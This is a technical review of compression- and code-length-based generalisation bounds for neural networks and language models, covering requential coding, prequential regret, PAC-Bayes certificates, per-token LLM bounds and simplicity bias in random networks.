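In July 2026 Qiu and colleagues published a code for the model alone that also avoids listing the weights. It trains a *student* network on text that the student itself generates. The sender uses a second network, the *teacher*, to choose which text. Sender and receiver share the student's architecture and starting weights, its training rule, the batch size, the number of steps and a seed. Only the sender needs the teacher. At each step:

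1. Both sides use the seed and the current student to define the same numbered list of candidate batches of text.
2. The sender compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to the candidates, and picks one by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the number of the chosen candidate.
4. The receiver regenerates that candidate from the seed, and both sides train the student on it.

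The number takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits. Suppose each batch is a single symbol. The student gives A and B probability 1/2 each, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. One suitable rule is to go down the list, accepting every A and accepting each B with probability 1/9, so the accepted symbol is an A nine times in ten. The KL divergence is 0.53 bits, whereas the prequential code takes 1 bit to send a particular symbol. Once the student has learned the teacher's probabilities, the KL divergence is zero, but the prequential code still averages 0.47 bits per symbol. Requential coding saves those bits because it can send any random draw from the teacher instead of a particular symbol.

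Each message also carries an overhead of up to 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits. This would exceed the saving for a single symbol, but it was negligible in the experiments because batches contained more than 100,000 tokens. The total length is then close to the sum of the KL divergences over all steps. To keep that sum small, Qiu and colleagues use a teacher with the same architecture and starting weights as the student and train it on real data, so that it stays only slightly ahead. From time to time they also reset the teacher to the student's weights and retrain it until it recovers its earlier loss. This retraining adds no bits because the student is not updated while it happens.

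Nobody could send a large network this way in practice, because the sender would have to examine about 2^KL candidates per message. Qiu and colleagues therefore draw each batch directly from the teacher and add up the KL divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. A generalisation bound needs only the length of a valid code, so nobody has to find the message itself. Qiu and colleagues estimate that the actual length would vary by under 1 per cent from run to run for a network with 100 million weights.

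The code describes the student, so compressing a teacher network that was trained in the ordinary way requires training a student to imitate it. Any guarantee then covers the student rather than the teacher. The code length also never falls during training, so information that the student later forgets still counts toward it.

For the networks with 100 million weights, the code length per token was roughly 10 to 100 times shorter than with prequential coding. When Qiu and colleagues compared networks at the same loss, the larger ones had shorter codes. This pattern cannot appear in codes that list the weights, because those codes get longer as the network grows. Working out how strong a guarantee these lengths give requires a separate calculation.

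### Predicting a gap and certifying one

The subtraction can be a useful statistic even though it is not a code length. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) define the *prequential regret* as the prequential length of the training labels minus their code length under the final network. They trained 540 image classifiers on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying depth, training settings, seed and sample. Among the networks with training accuracy above 85 per cent, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalisation gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. The best alternative measure reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for errors.

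A strong correlation is unsurprising, because the prequential code scores each block of labels with a network that has not yet trained on it. The code length per label is an average loss on unseen data, so subtracting the final training loss gives a regret close to a measured generalisation gap. Under the published schedule, the last of about 40 blocks contains roughly 1,800 images, and the network that scores it has trained on the other 13,200, which is nearly the same as an ordinary validation test. The regret needs no extra data, but computing it requires training the network in many stages.

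Yang and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, measured against the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces. The proof requires the final network to give the training labels at least the probability they have among all label sequences that could have led to the same weights. The learner with eight labels does not meet this condition. Its final model gives the observed sequence a probability of about 1/24, but the condition requires at least 1/8, because eight equally likely sequences contain seven 1s.

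The condition is hard to check for neural networks, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if the labels can be inferred from the weights. This seems likely when training is deterministic, because changing one label would normally change at least a few of the millions of weights.

Their generalisation bound has a more basic problem. It builds on a theorem by Avrim Blum and John Langford, in which a random split divides a pool of examples into m for training and n for testing. (This is the paper's notation, so n is here the number of test examples.) The receiver knows all the inputs in the pool, so the code may depend on them. Suppose a network makes a errors on the training set. The theorem rules out b errors on the test set if a random split would put at least b of the a + b errors there with a probability below a certain threshold. For deterministic training, Yang and colleagues'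 threshold is

(δ/2) · 2^(−2E[R]/δ) / C(m+n, m),

where E[R] is the expected regret and C(m+n, m) is the number of possible splits. The division by C(m+n, m) arises because their message also has to identify the split.

To test whether the bound can exclude anything, set b = n, so that the network is wrong on every test example. The probability that a random split puts n of the a + n errors in the test set is

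C(n+a, a) / C(m+n, m),

which is at least 1/C(m+n, m). The threshold is always lower than that, even if the regret is zero. The inequality therefore appears to allow a test error of 100 per cent in every case.

With five training and five test examples, for instance, there are 252 possible splits. A split that puts the five examples a network gets right in the training set and the five it gets wrong in the test set has a probability of 1/252. At δ = 0.05 and zero regret, the bound excludes only outcomes less likely than 1/10,080, so it allows this one. More examples do not help, because the number of splits also grows. The version for randomised training contains the same term and also allows a test error of 100 per cent.

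The regret is therefore good evidence about which of these classifiers have larger gaps, but the theorems do not bound the gap of any of them.

### Measuring what a model has learned

Other measures of how much a model has learned use the same subtraction. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the prequential length of the training labels and subtract n times the final model's average test loss, where n is the number of training examples. The prequential regret subtracts the loss on the training data instead.

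Regret and excess description length can differ greatly when the labels are random. Suppose a network memorises 10,000 coin-toss labels but still assigns probability 1/2 to each label on new inputs. The prequential length is about 10,000 bits and the final training cost is close to zero, so the regret is about 10,000 bits, which correctly indicates a large gap between training and test cost. The network has learned nothing that helps on new data, so the test cost is 1 bit per label and the excess description length is about zero.

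Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess description length is non-negative on average if no training step is expected to increase the true loss. Training too long on the same examples can make it negative. They designed the measure to tell whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something new or brings out an ability it already had. Test accuracy before fine-tuning cannot distinguish these cases, since a model can get the same score whether the ability is hidden or missing. Excess description length depends on the training algorithm as well as the data, so comparisons should keep the algorithm fixed.

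Finzi and colleagues consider all probabilistic programs that run within a time limit and choose the one that minimises its own length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with it. They call the program's length the *epiplexity* of the data and the remaining bits the time-bounded entropy. The construction is Rissanen's two-part code with a time limit, so epiplexity depends on the computing time available as well as the data. A short program produces the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, but no fast program can predict that output any better than it could predict coin tosses, so the output has almost no epiplexity.

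Since nobody can search all programs, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks and measuring their code lengths. The prequential subtraction usually gives an estimate several times larger than requential coding does, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order. Finzi and colleagues recommend the subtraction for rough comparisons because it needs only the loss curve of an ordinary training run.

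In one experiment, language models had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple rule. The results differed greatly between equally short rules. The models learned rule 15 almost at once, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output had maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity. On rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

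## How tight are the bounds for neural networks and language models?

For most neural networks, the best program-length bound on error is several times the measured test error. The gap has narrowed since 2017 as codes have become shorter. Language models have a further advantage because they usually train on more tokens than they have weights, whereas image classifiers tend to have many more weights than training images.

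### Image classifiers

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with more weights than training examples. The networks, some with millions of weights, sorted handwritten digits from MNIST into two groups. MNIST is a standard dataset with 60,000 training images. A bound based on VC dimension is already vacuous on MNIST when the first layer has 72 units.

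They applied the PAC-Bayes bound to a network that redraws its weights at random for every prediction:

1. Train an ordinary network by gradient descent.
2. Surround its weights with a Gaussian distribution Q that has a separate width for each weight. The prior P is another Gaussian, with a centre fixed before training.
3. Continue with gradient descent on the bound itself, which adjusts the centre and widths of Q. Wider distributions can lower the divergence from the prior, but they cause more training errors.
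4. Choose the width of the prior from a fixed list. The jth width gets the share 6δ/(π²j²) of the permitted failure probability, and these shares add up to δ.

The bounds on error were between 16 and 22 per cent, while a test on held-out images guaranteed an error of at most about 3 per cent. With 60,000 examples, a bound of 16 per cent allows a divergence of at most about 15,000 bits. Storing a million weights at 32 bits each would take 32 million bits.

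Later work compressed the network first, with codes like those in the previous section. The table compares results from two such papers on MNIST with all ten digits and on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Source | Data | Code length in bits | Certified error | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* | MNIST | 50,000 | 46% | 90% |
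| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST | 3,000 | 11.55% | 90% |
| *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* | ImageNet | 2.9 million | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | ImageNet | 370,000 | 94.1% | 99.9% |

Ordinary networks do far better than this on real tests. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, measured a test error of 0.5 per cent for a small network on MNIST. The 30 ImageNet networks in Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, have test errors of 12 to 30 per cent.

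The code length accounts for only a small part of the 94.1 per cent certified error. If a 370,000-bit network made no errors on the 1.28 million training images, the exact noise-free bound would be about 18 per cent. Most of the certified error must therefore come from training errors that the compressed network makes but a full-sized network would not.

*Position* (2025), an audit of generalisation measures, objects that a bound that depends on a large training error in the compressed network arguably measures the quality of the compression scheme rather than explaining why the original network generalises. The audit also found that the KL divergence in these bounds hardly changes with the number of training examples, although a good measure of generalisation should reflect how the problem changes as data accumulate. Both points weaken the claim in Lotfi and colleagues' title that such bounds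 can "explain" generalisation, but neither makes the bounds invalid.

### What language models require

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). This loss has no upper limit because the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, but the proofs for error rates require a loss with an upper limit.

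*Prediction smoothing* supplies the limit by mixing the model's probabilities with a uniform guess. If p is the model's probability for a token and V is the size of the vocabulary, the smoothed probability is

(1 − α)p + α/V.

The loss on any token then cannot exceed ln(V/α), and smoothing raises it by at most −ln(1 − α). With a vocabulary of 50,257 and α = 0.05, the limit is about 13.8 nats and the increase is at most about 0.05 nats.

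The tokens of a text also depend on one another, so they are not independent examples. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, describe two ways Lotfi and co-authors dealt with this in 2024. One was to treat each document as an independent example, but there are far fewer documents than weights. A model with a billion weights at 4 bits each, trained on 10 million documents of 2,000 tokens, has 400 bits of program per document, so its bound is vacuous. Lotfi and co-authors reached non-vacuous bounds this way only by compressing models more than a hundredfold, which badly damaged their performance.

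The other way was to work token by token, comparing the loss of a hypothesis fixed in advance on each token with its expected loss given all the preceding text. The difference may depend on earlier tokens, but its expected value is zero whatever they were. The running total of these differences is called a martingale, and it satisfies much the same inequalities as a sum of independent terms. A union bound over programs then works as before. In the example above, the 20 billion tokens count as 20 billion examples, and the model has only 0.2 bits of program per token.

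This change also narrows the guarantee, which now applies only to contexts that occur in the training text, with just the next token drawn afresh. The theorem does not bound the loss on new contexts, such as those in a new document.

### The per-token bound

Let D be the number of training tokens and C the code length in nats per training token. (C also includes a confidence term, which is negligible for large D.) The 2024 bound on the gap between expected and training loss was proportional to √C. Finzi and colleagues used an inequality that takes account of how much the losses vary, and obtained

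ΔC + Σ√C,

where Δ is the upper limit on the loss. The quantity Σ is small if the losses stay close to what the model would expect if the text followed its own predictions. As with the Bernstein form for noisy labels, the large range Δ now multiplies C instead of √C, which is a great improvement when C is small.

Substituting the limit ln(V/α) for Δ and adding the cost of smoothing turns the first term into

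C ln V + C ln(1/α) − ln(1 − α).

The last two parts are smallest at α = C/(1 + C), where together they are at most √(2C). Hence, with high probability,

expected loss of the smoothed model ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C.

The table shows this calculation for a model with a billion parameters, 20 training tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,257. Σ is set to 0.1, roughly the value Finzi and colleagues report.

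| Bits per parameter | C | C ln V | (Σ + √2)√C | Certified gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.139 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 0.555 | 6.00 | 1.13 | 7.13 |

A uniform guess over a vocabulary of V tokens has a loss of ln V, or 10.8 nats, so a bound is non-vacuous only if it is below that. If the training loss is about 2 nats, which is typical, the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 9.1 nats with uncompressed 16-bit weights, 4.1 with 4-bit weights and 2.7 with 1-bit weights. With 4-bit weights, the guarantee is 2.06 nats above the training loss, so the probability the model typically gives to the correct token could be about an eighth as high as in training. With 1-bit weights, the gap is 0.66 nats, and the probability could be about half as high.

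Quantising the weights usually raises the training loss, and the bound has to include that increase. At 3 bits per parameter, Finzi and colleagues allow 0.1 nats for it and get a total gap of about 1.8 nats. They tested their theory on the Pythia open models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using checkpoints trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio is close to the best one for a fixed amount of computation.

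The bound improves as the Pythia models grow, because their losses vary less and quantisation does less damage. But C stays the same if the numbers of bits and tokens per parameter are fixed. At 3 bits per parameter, the terms C ln V and √(2C) alone add 1.6 nats at any scale. The certified gap can approach zero only if the code grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

### Larger models and repeated data

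The requential code of July 2026 has this property. Qiu and colleagues found code lengths of around 1 bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, including models with about a billion parameters. Their guarantee was tighter than the one for 4-bit quantisation, even though they assumed that quantisation caused no loss of accuracy.

Their clearest figures come from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that they split into single characters, with a vocabulary of 96. At 20 tokens per parameter, the certified gap fell to 0.26 nats for a model with 247 million parameters. By the formula above, this implies a code of less than half a bit per parameter. When every model trained on the same 2 billion characters, the bound on the loss itself fell from 1.51 nats at 1.7 million parameters to 1.38 nats at 247 million. Uniform guessing has a loss of 4.56 nats.

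Excluding the smallest models, the code length per parameter fell with model size as a power law. If that continues, C and the certified gap both approach zero. Finzi and colleagues made the same extrapolation in 2025 from the prequential subtraction, which is not a valid code. Qiu and colleagues add that if models had not become more compressible, the generalisation gap might have stopped shrinking with scale. However, their bound is only an upper limit, so the real gap could keep shrinking even if the bound did not.

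Repeated data had the opposite effect. Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several passes over 100 million tokens. The guarantee was best after about one pass. After that, the training loss kept falling, but the code length rose fast enough to outweigh the improvement. They interpret this rise in code length as gradual memorisation, though some of it may instead be information that the network has since forgotten but the requential code still includes.

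### Fine-tuned models and prompts

A guarantee for fine-tuning can be much tighter, because the code only has to describe a change to an existing model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) studies training that rewards a model for answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems or programs with unit tests.

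A language model samples its tokens at random, so it may get a problem right once and wrong the next time. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as part of the input. The answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the weights, so the usual proof applies.

They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and trained a large adapter (a set of changes to the weights) by reinforcement learning. They then used this "teacher" to train a "student" with a tiny adapter of 3,984 numbers. Rounding each number to one of five values reduced the adapter to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. The last column of the table, calculated from their formula with δ = 0.05, shows how far the guaranteed accuracy is below the student's measured accuracy on a sample of its training problems.

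| Task | Training problems | Adapter in bits | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so the bound certifies that fine-tuning improved the student's performance on new problems. Training a tiny adapter by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the guarantee by 15 per cent on average. The teacher's size does not affect the guarantee.

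As with the safety classifier in the previous section, the original weights must not depend on the sample. This is hard to check here because many of the problems come from public collections that Qwen's developers may have used.

For prompts, the tightness of the bound depends mostly on the number of examples. Madras and colleagues report that in 2023 Akinwande and co-authors proved bounds for ImageNet classification prompts that were often within a few percentage points of the test error. A 200-bit prompt tried on 1.28 million images has a penalty of only 0.7 percentage points. Madras and colleagues had at most 160 examples per prompt in their hate-speech task, so the prior mattered much more. Including a description of the task in the prior shortened the code for the prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" from 57 bits to 39, which lowered its bound from 82 to 64 per cent with 160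 examples. The prompt's test error was 14.5 per cent.

### Certifying the network that people use

Most of these guarantees cover a compressed, smoothed or randomised model, but people use the original. They could use the compressed model instead if it is good enough. Zhu and colleagues' student models kept 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy. Qiu and colleagues also treat their student network as a lossy compression of the teacher, much like a quantised copy.

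Another approach is to measure how often the original and compressed models disagree. If the original is wrong on some input, either the compressed model is wrong too or the two give different answers. So the original's true error is at most the compressed model's true error plus the rate of disagreement. Estimating that rate requires new inputs but no labels.

Bazinet and colleagues used this to certify unmodified networks. They trained a second network on part of the data, froze it, and used the rest to train an adapter of about 300 bits. On MNIST, the error bound was 2.45 per cent for this compressed network and 3.45 per cent for the original. On CIFAR-10, the bounds were 20 and 35 per cent, and the 15-point difference came from disagreement between the two networks. The original's test error on CIFAR-10 was only 5.8 per cent.

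Code length contributed little to these results. On CIFAR-10 the adapter barely improved on the frozen network, so the guarantee was close to an ordinary test of that network on unseen data. The tightest variant dropped the adapter, trained a network on a random subset of the data and tested it on the rest, which gave bounds of 1.8 per cent on MNIST and 17 per cent on CIFAR-10.

Than and Phan claim guarantees for unmodified ImageNet networks without a second model. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and add a penalty to the training error. Their best certificates are between 30 and 46 per cent. But the penalty depends only on how many training images fall into each region. With their simplest division, it is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks, whatever their size.

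Such a bound cannot be valid for a model trained on the same images, although the theorem allows such models. A lookup table could store every training image with its label and give one fixed answer for any other image. It would make no training errors, so the theorem would guarantee a true error of at most 36.65 per cent, but its true error would be about 99.9 per cent. The mistake seems to be in a step of the proof that replaces the trained network with one that does not depend on the sample. The measured test errors are all below the certificates, but the theorem does not explain why.

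### The uniform convergence objection

In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter raised a more fundamental doubt in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. Uniform convergence means that training error is close to true error for every hypothesis in a set at once. Most classical bounds rely on it, and the program-length bound uses a weighted version that allows a larger gap between the two errors for longer programs.

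An artificial example shows how a learner can generalise well without uniform convergence. Each input is a string of 100 random bits, and its correct label is the first bit. The learner sees 1,000 examples and returns a program that outputs the first bit, except on the 1,000 strings made by flipping every bit of a training input, where it outputs the wrong answer. A random string is almost never one of these, so the program has no training errors and a true error of practically zero.

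For any sample, the opposite sample was just as likely, and from it the learner would have returned a program that is wrong on every example in the original sample. The set of programs the learner might return therefore always includes one with a training error of 100 per cent on the original sample and a true error near zero. No useful uniform guarantee in both directions can hold for that set.

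A bound that only limits true error from above does not fail in this way, because the training error here is higher than the true error. But the program-length bound is also vacuous for this learner, because the learner's program has to store 1,000 strings of 100 bits each, far more than the 1,000 bits in the list of labels.

Comparison with a compressed model solves the problem in this case. Without its exceptions, the program might take 40 bits, which gives a bound of 3.2 per cent at δ = 0.01. If the long and short programs agree on 1,000 new unlabelled inputs, the long program's true error is at most half a percentage point above that bound, with a probability of at least 98 per cent. For real networks, the tightness of the guarantee depends on the compressed model. On CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues' compressed network disagreed with the original too often for a tight guarantee.

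### Why not just use a test set?

A held-out test set gives tighter guarantees with much less effort. With 10,000 labelled examples that played no part in training, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

√(ln(1/δ)/(2 × 10,000)),

or 1.5 percentage points at δ = 0.01. This holds for the network people actually use, however many weights it has, and nobody has to compress anything. The test set can even serve to choose among 1,000 finished networks, in which case the margin rises to 2.4 points.

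Held-out test data would also have given tighter bounds in the experiments described above. Zhu and colleagues measured the student's accuracy on 4,096 of its training problems. If they had kept those problems out of training, their formula for independent data would have given a margin of 2.4 percentage points instead of 6 to 11. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 10,000 unlabelled images in each experiment to measure disagreement. If those images had been labelled, they would have given upper bounds on the error of about 0.7 per cent on MNIST and 6.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, instead of 3.45 and 35 per cent.

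In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) freeze a language model and a second network that breaks the model's internal activity down into a dictionary of features, then bound the loss by counting the sets of features that might be active. If 10,000 out of 30,000 features are active, the penalty with 50,000 held-out samples is about 46 per cent of the loss's range. Hoeffding's inequality for the frozen model gives 0.7 per cent. They concede that the simpler bound is tighter, but say that it provides no structural insight. Because the model is frozen, however, the number of active features cannot affect how well held-out data estimate its loss.

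A compression bound leaves all the labelled data for training, and on some of Langford's small data sets it gave a better guarantee than holding out test data. In the hate-speech task, however, holding out would have given the better guarantee. Testing one finished prompt on 80 of the 160 examples would have given a margin of 12 points at 90 per cent confidence, while the best compression bound was 34 points above the training error.

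The stronger argument for compression bounds is that they relate the gap to quantities that a test does not measure. The per-token bound shows that a low training loss implies a low loss on fresh tokens when the code is short compared with the training text, and that halving the code length tightens the bound as much as doubling the number of tokens. It also shows that a network with a billion parameters need not have a large gap. Researchers can compare these predictions with test results while varying the model's size, the amount of data or the number of passes.

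An upper limit well above the real error leaves most of a network's success unexplained. Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16 per cent shows that their networks learned something real about handwritten digits, but it does not explain why the networks were wrong on only about 3 per cent of new images.

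## Do neural networks favour short programs?

The program-length bound applies to any network with a short description, but it does not show that ordinary training tends to find such networks. The training objective normally contains no term for program length. Several theorists argue that training favours them anyway, and that this explains why networks with far more weights than training examples still generalise. Their evidence is strongest for small networks with random weights and much weaker for large trained networks.

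### Networks compiled from programs

In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) work out what would follow if a learner did return the shortest network that fits the data. They assume that a short program generates the labels, and they define a small Python-like language for such programs. Variables hold non-negative whole numbers or true/false values. A program can add, subtract, compare, multiply by a constant, choose between two values and repeat a block in a for loop. Every loop runs a finite number of times, so every program halts.

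A fixed recipe compiles any of these programs into an ordinary feed-forward network. Each variable gets its own unit, and each statement becomes one or more layers. The units compute σ(x) = max(x, 0), which is enough to build the other operations. For example, the expression

σ(x + 1) + σ(x − 1) − 2σ(x)

is 1 when x = 0 and 0 at every other whole number, so it tests whether x equals zero. A for loop becomes many copies of the layers for its body, with an extra unit that cancels the effect of the copies after the last pass.

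The copies make the network very deep but hardly lengthen its description. Chatterjee and Sudijono's code for networks has a symbol for "repeat this block k times", and writing k takes only about log₂ k bits. For a program with L statements, V variables and no value above B, the description has at most a constant times L³V² log₂ B symbols. The shortest network that fits the data can be no longer than this, and the usual counting argument then applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error is at most ε if the number of examples is

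n = (c·L³V² ln B + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where c is an unspecified constant.

The main example is primality. To test a number x, the program multiplies every pair of numbers from 2 to x and counts how many products equal x. If x is above 1 and the count is zero, x is prime. Multiplication is itself a loop of additions, so the program has three nested loops, with 11 statements and 9 variables. If the inputs go up to N, the values go up to N², and the expected error is at most a constant times (ln N)/n. Always answering "not prime" has an error rate of only about 1/ln N, so the guarantee is useful only when n is much larger than (ln N)².

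The constants are large. L³V² is 107,811, so even with c = 1, an error of 1 per cent on numbers up to a million would require 298 million examples, about 300 times as many as there are numbers. Numbers up to a trillion would require about 600 million examples, a small fraction of the possible inputs. By comparison, the ordinary length bound for a 45-character Python program that tests primality falls to 1 per cent with about 25,000 examples.

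The compiled network would be too large to build. For numbers up to 1,000, each loop becomes about a million copies of its body, so three nested loops produce about 10^18 copies of the innermost block. The shortest network might be smaller, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it. Like the original Occam theorem, it relies on there being few short descriptions, and its proof doesn't involve gradient descent.

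Chatterjee and Sudijono also extend the result to noisy data. If a share ρ of the labels is corrupted in any way, the shortest network that fits the data has an error of at most a constant times ρ, plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. This is tempered overfitting, as with shortest programs in a universal language.

### Weight decay and program length

Practitioners seldom minimise description length, but they routinely use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that, for one kind of network, the smallest weights and the shortest program are closely related.

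The network is a looped transformer. It applies the same block of layers again and again and adds a blank position to its working memory at each step, so it can run any computation. Its weights have constant precision: each is a multiple of a fixed step s, up to a fixed maximum. Let m be the sum of |weight/s|^p over all the weights, where p = 2 corresponds to ordinary weight decay. A zero weight adds nothing to m, and the smallest possible non-zero weight adds 1. Musat's theorem is that the smallest m of any network that computes f is approximately

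K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The ratio of the two quantities tends to 1 as K(f) grows.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. At most m weights are non-zero, so removing every unit whose incoming weights are all zero leaves at most about m units. Each non-zero weight then takes about log₂ m bits to locate, and its value takes only a few more. The whole network can be written in m log₂ m bits plus a multiple of m, so K(f) cannot be much larger than m log₂ m. For example, locating the weights in a network with 1,000 non-zero weights takes about 10,000 bits.

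The other half turns a program into a network. Musat stores the program's bits in the positions of the non-zero entries of a large, mostly zero matrix. These entries all equal s. Choosing k positions among b² can encode log₂ C(b², k) bits, which is close to k log₂ k when the matrix is large and sparse enough. A small circuit reads the entries one by one, and the rest of the network simulates a universal machine that runs the program. For long programs, the circuit and the simulator add a negligible amount to m.

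The limiting formula is accurate only for extremely long programs. For a program of a million bits, Musat's formulas give a matrix with about 375,000 non-zero entries, more than seven times the 50,000 that the limiting formula gives. At a billion bits, the ratio is still 2.9.

A generalisation bound follows from the first half of the proof, because a network with small m has a short description. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network that fits the training data and halts on all inputs satisfies

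true error < (m log₂ m + C·m + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For networks with training errors, the bound adds the square root of the right-hand side to the training error. The total number of weights does not appear in the bound, so a very large network with few non-zero weights can have a good guarantee. But the constant C is unspecified, and even ignoring C, the first term requires about 13 million examples for an error of 1 per cent when m = 10,000.

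Musat also shows that minimising the loss plus a suitable multiple of m gives a two-part code whose total length is close to the shortest possible in relative terms. The multiple must be about log₂ of the shortest total length, or about 20 bits per unit of m for a total of a million bits. The program in this code could still be much longer than the one in the shortest code. If the shortest total is 10 million bits, including a 10,000-bit program, a total 1 per cent longer could include a program ten times as long.

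All this concerns the *global optimum*, the best possible network, not the network that training reaches. No algorithm can always find the optimum, because its norm would then give a computable estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem also requires a looped architecture. For ordinary networks, Musat points to a 2025 result by Jacot that relates weight norm to circuit size, but some functions with short programs need far larger circuits.

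Musat doubts that the equivalence extends to random weights. Suppose we draw the weights of wider and wider looped transformers independently from one distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small norms almost never occur. If it stays finite, almost every network never produces any output. Giving each function a prior weight that falls exponentially with its smallest m also fails, because there are roughly 2^(m log₂ m) functions at each m. This outgrows any fixed exponential, so the prior weights add up to infinity. Musat leaves open whether distributions with infinitely many expected non-zero weights could still favour short programs.

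### Which functions do random networks compute?

Experiments on finite, non-looped networks have been more encouraging. In 2018 Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found that networks with random weights compute simple functions much more often than complex ones. But they had no way to change this preference substantially, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalise.

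Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, found a way to vary it. Their inputs are the 128 strings of 7 bits, so a function is a string of 128 binary labels, and there are 2^128 possible functions. They drew the weights of a 10-layer network from a Gaussian distribution 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. As a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, they used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the method behind many file compressors.

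In networks with tanh units, the standard deviation of the weights, σ, controls the preference for simple functions. At σ = 1, the networks produced functions at each level of complexity about equally often. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity K, so the probability of each individual function must fall roughly as 2^(−K). At σ = 8, the networks are in a chaotic regime, and most of the functions they produced were complex.

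A slightly weaker preference is enough to cause this. If each function has probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the functions of complexity K together have probability proportional to 2^((1−α)K). The table compares functions at K = 100 with functions at K = 20.

| α | Probability of K = 100 relative to K = 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 256 |
| 0.75 | 1 million |
| 0.5 | 1 trillion |
| 0 (every function equally likely) | 10^24 |

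Mingard and colleagues estimate that at σ = 8 the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function. But the average probability is 2^(−128), so each of the simplest functions has a probability of only about 3 in 100 trillion.

They then trained the σ = 1 and σ = 8 networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, starting from 1,000 random settings of the weights, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the σ = 1 networks made far fewer errors than the σ = 8 networks. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picks at random among all functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing on any target. In a related test with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, no solution had a complexity much above 70 at σ = 1 or much below 70 at σ = 8. Because only the scale of the initial weights differed, this is good evidence that the initial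 preference affects generalisation.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, described the bias as strong enough to counteract the growth in the number of functions. The 2025 version says the bias "exactly counteracts" this growth. "Exactly" is a strong word when the distribution is only nearly flat and was measured with a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.

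Part of the pattern would appear with almost any random process. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a seed that generates a numbered list of random networks. A function with probability P(f) first appears after about 1/P(f) entries, so its position takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. High-probability functions therefore have short descriptions, apart from the fixed length of the program that generates the list. But a simple function can be rare. If a coin toss decides each of the 128 labels, the function that always answers 0 has probability 2^(−128). The informative result in these experiments is that simple functions come up so often at σ = 1.

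*Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for neural networks to favour short programs. Fink proves that adding layers to a simplified model moves the distribution of its outputs towards algorithmic probability, under which outputs with short programs are the most likely. With still more layers, the distribution concentrates on the two constant functions, true and false.

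### From random weights to trained networks

The random-network distribution is a valid prior because the architecture and σ are fixed before the data are seen. The exact noise-free bound therefore holds with log₂(1/P(f)) in place of program length. With 64 examples and δ = 0.01, a function that one random network in 1,000 computes has an error bound of 16 per cent if it fits all the examples. At σ = 8, even the simplest functions have a bound of 43 per cent.

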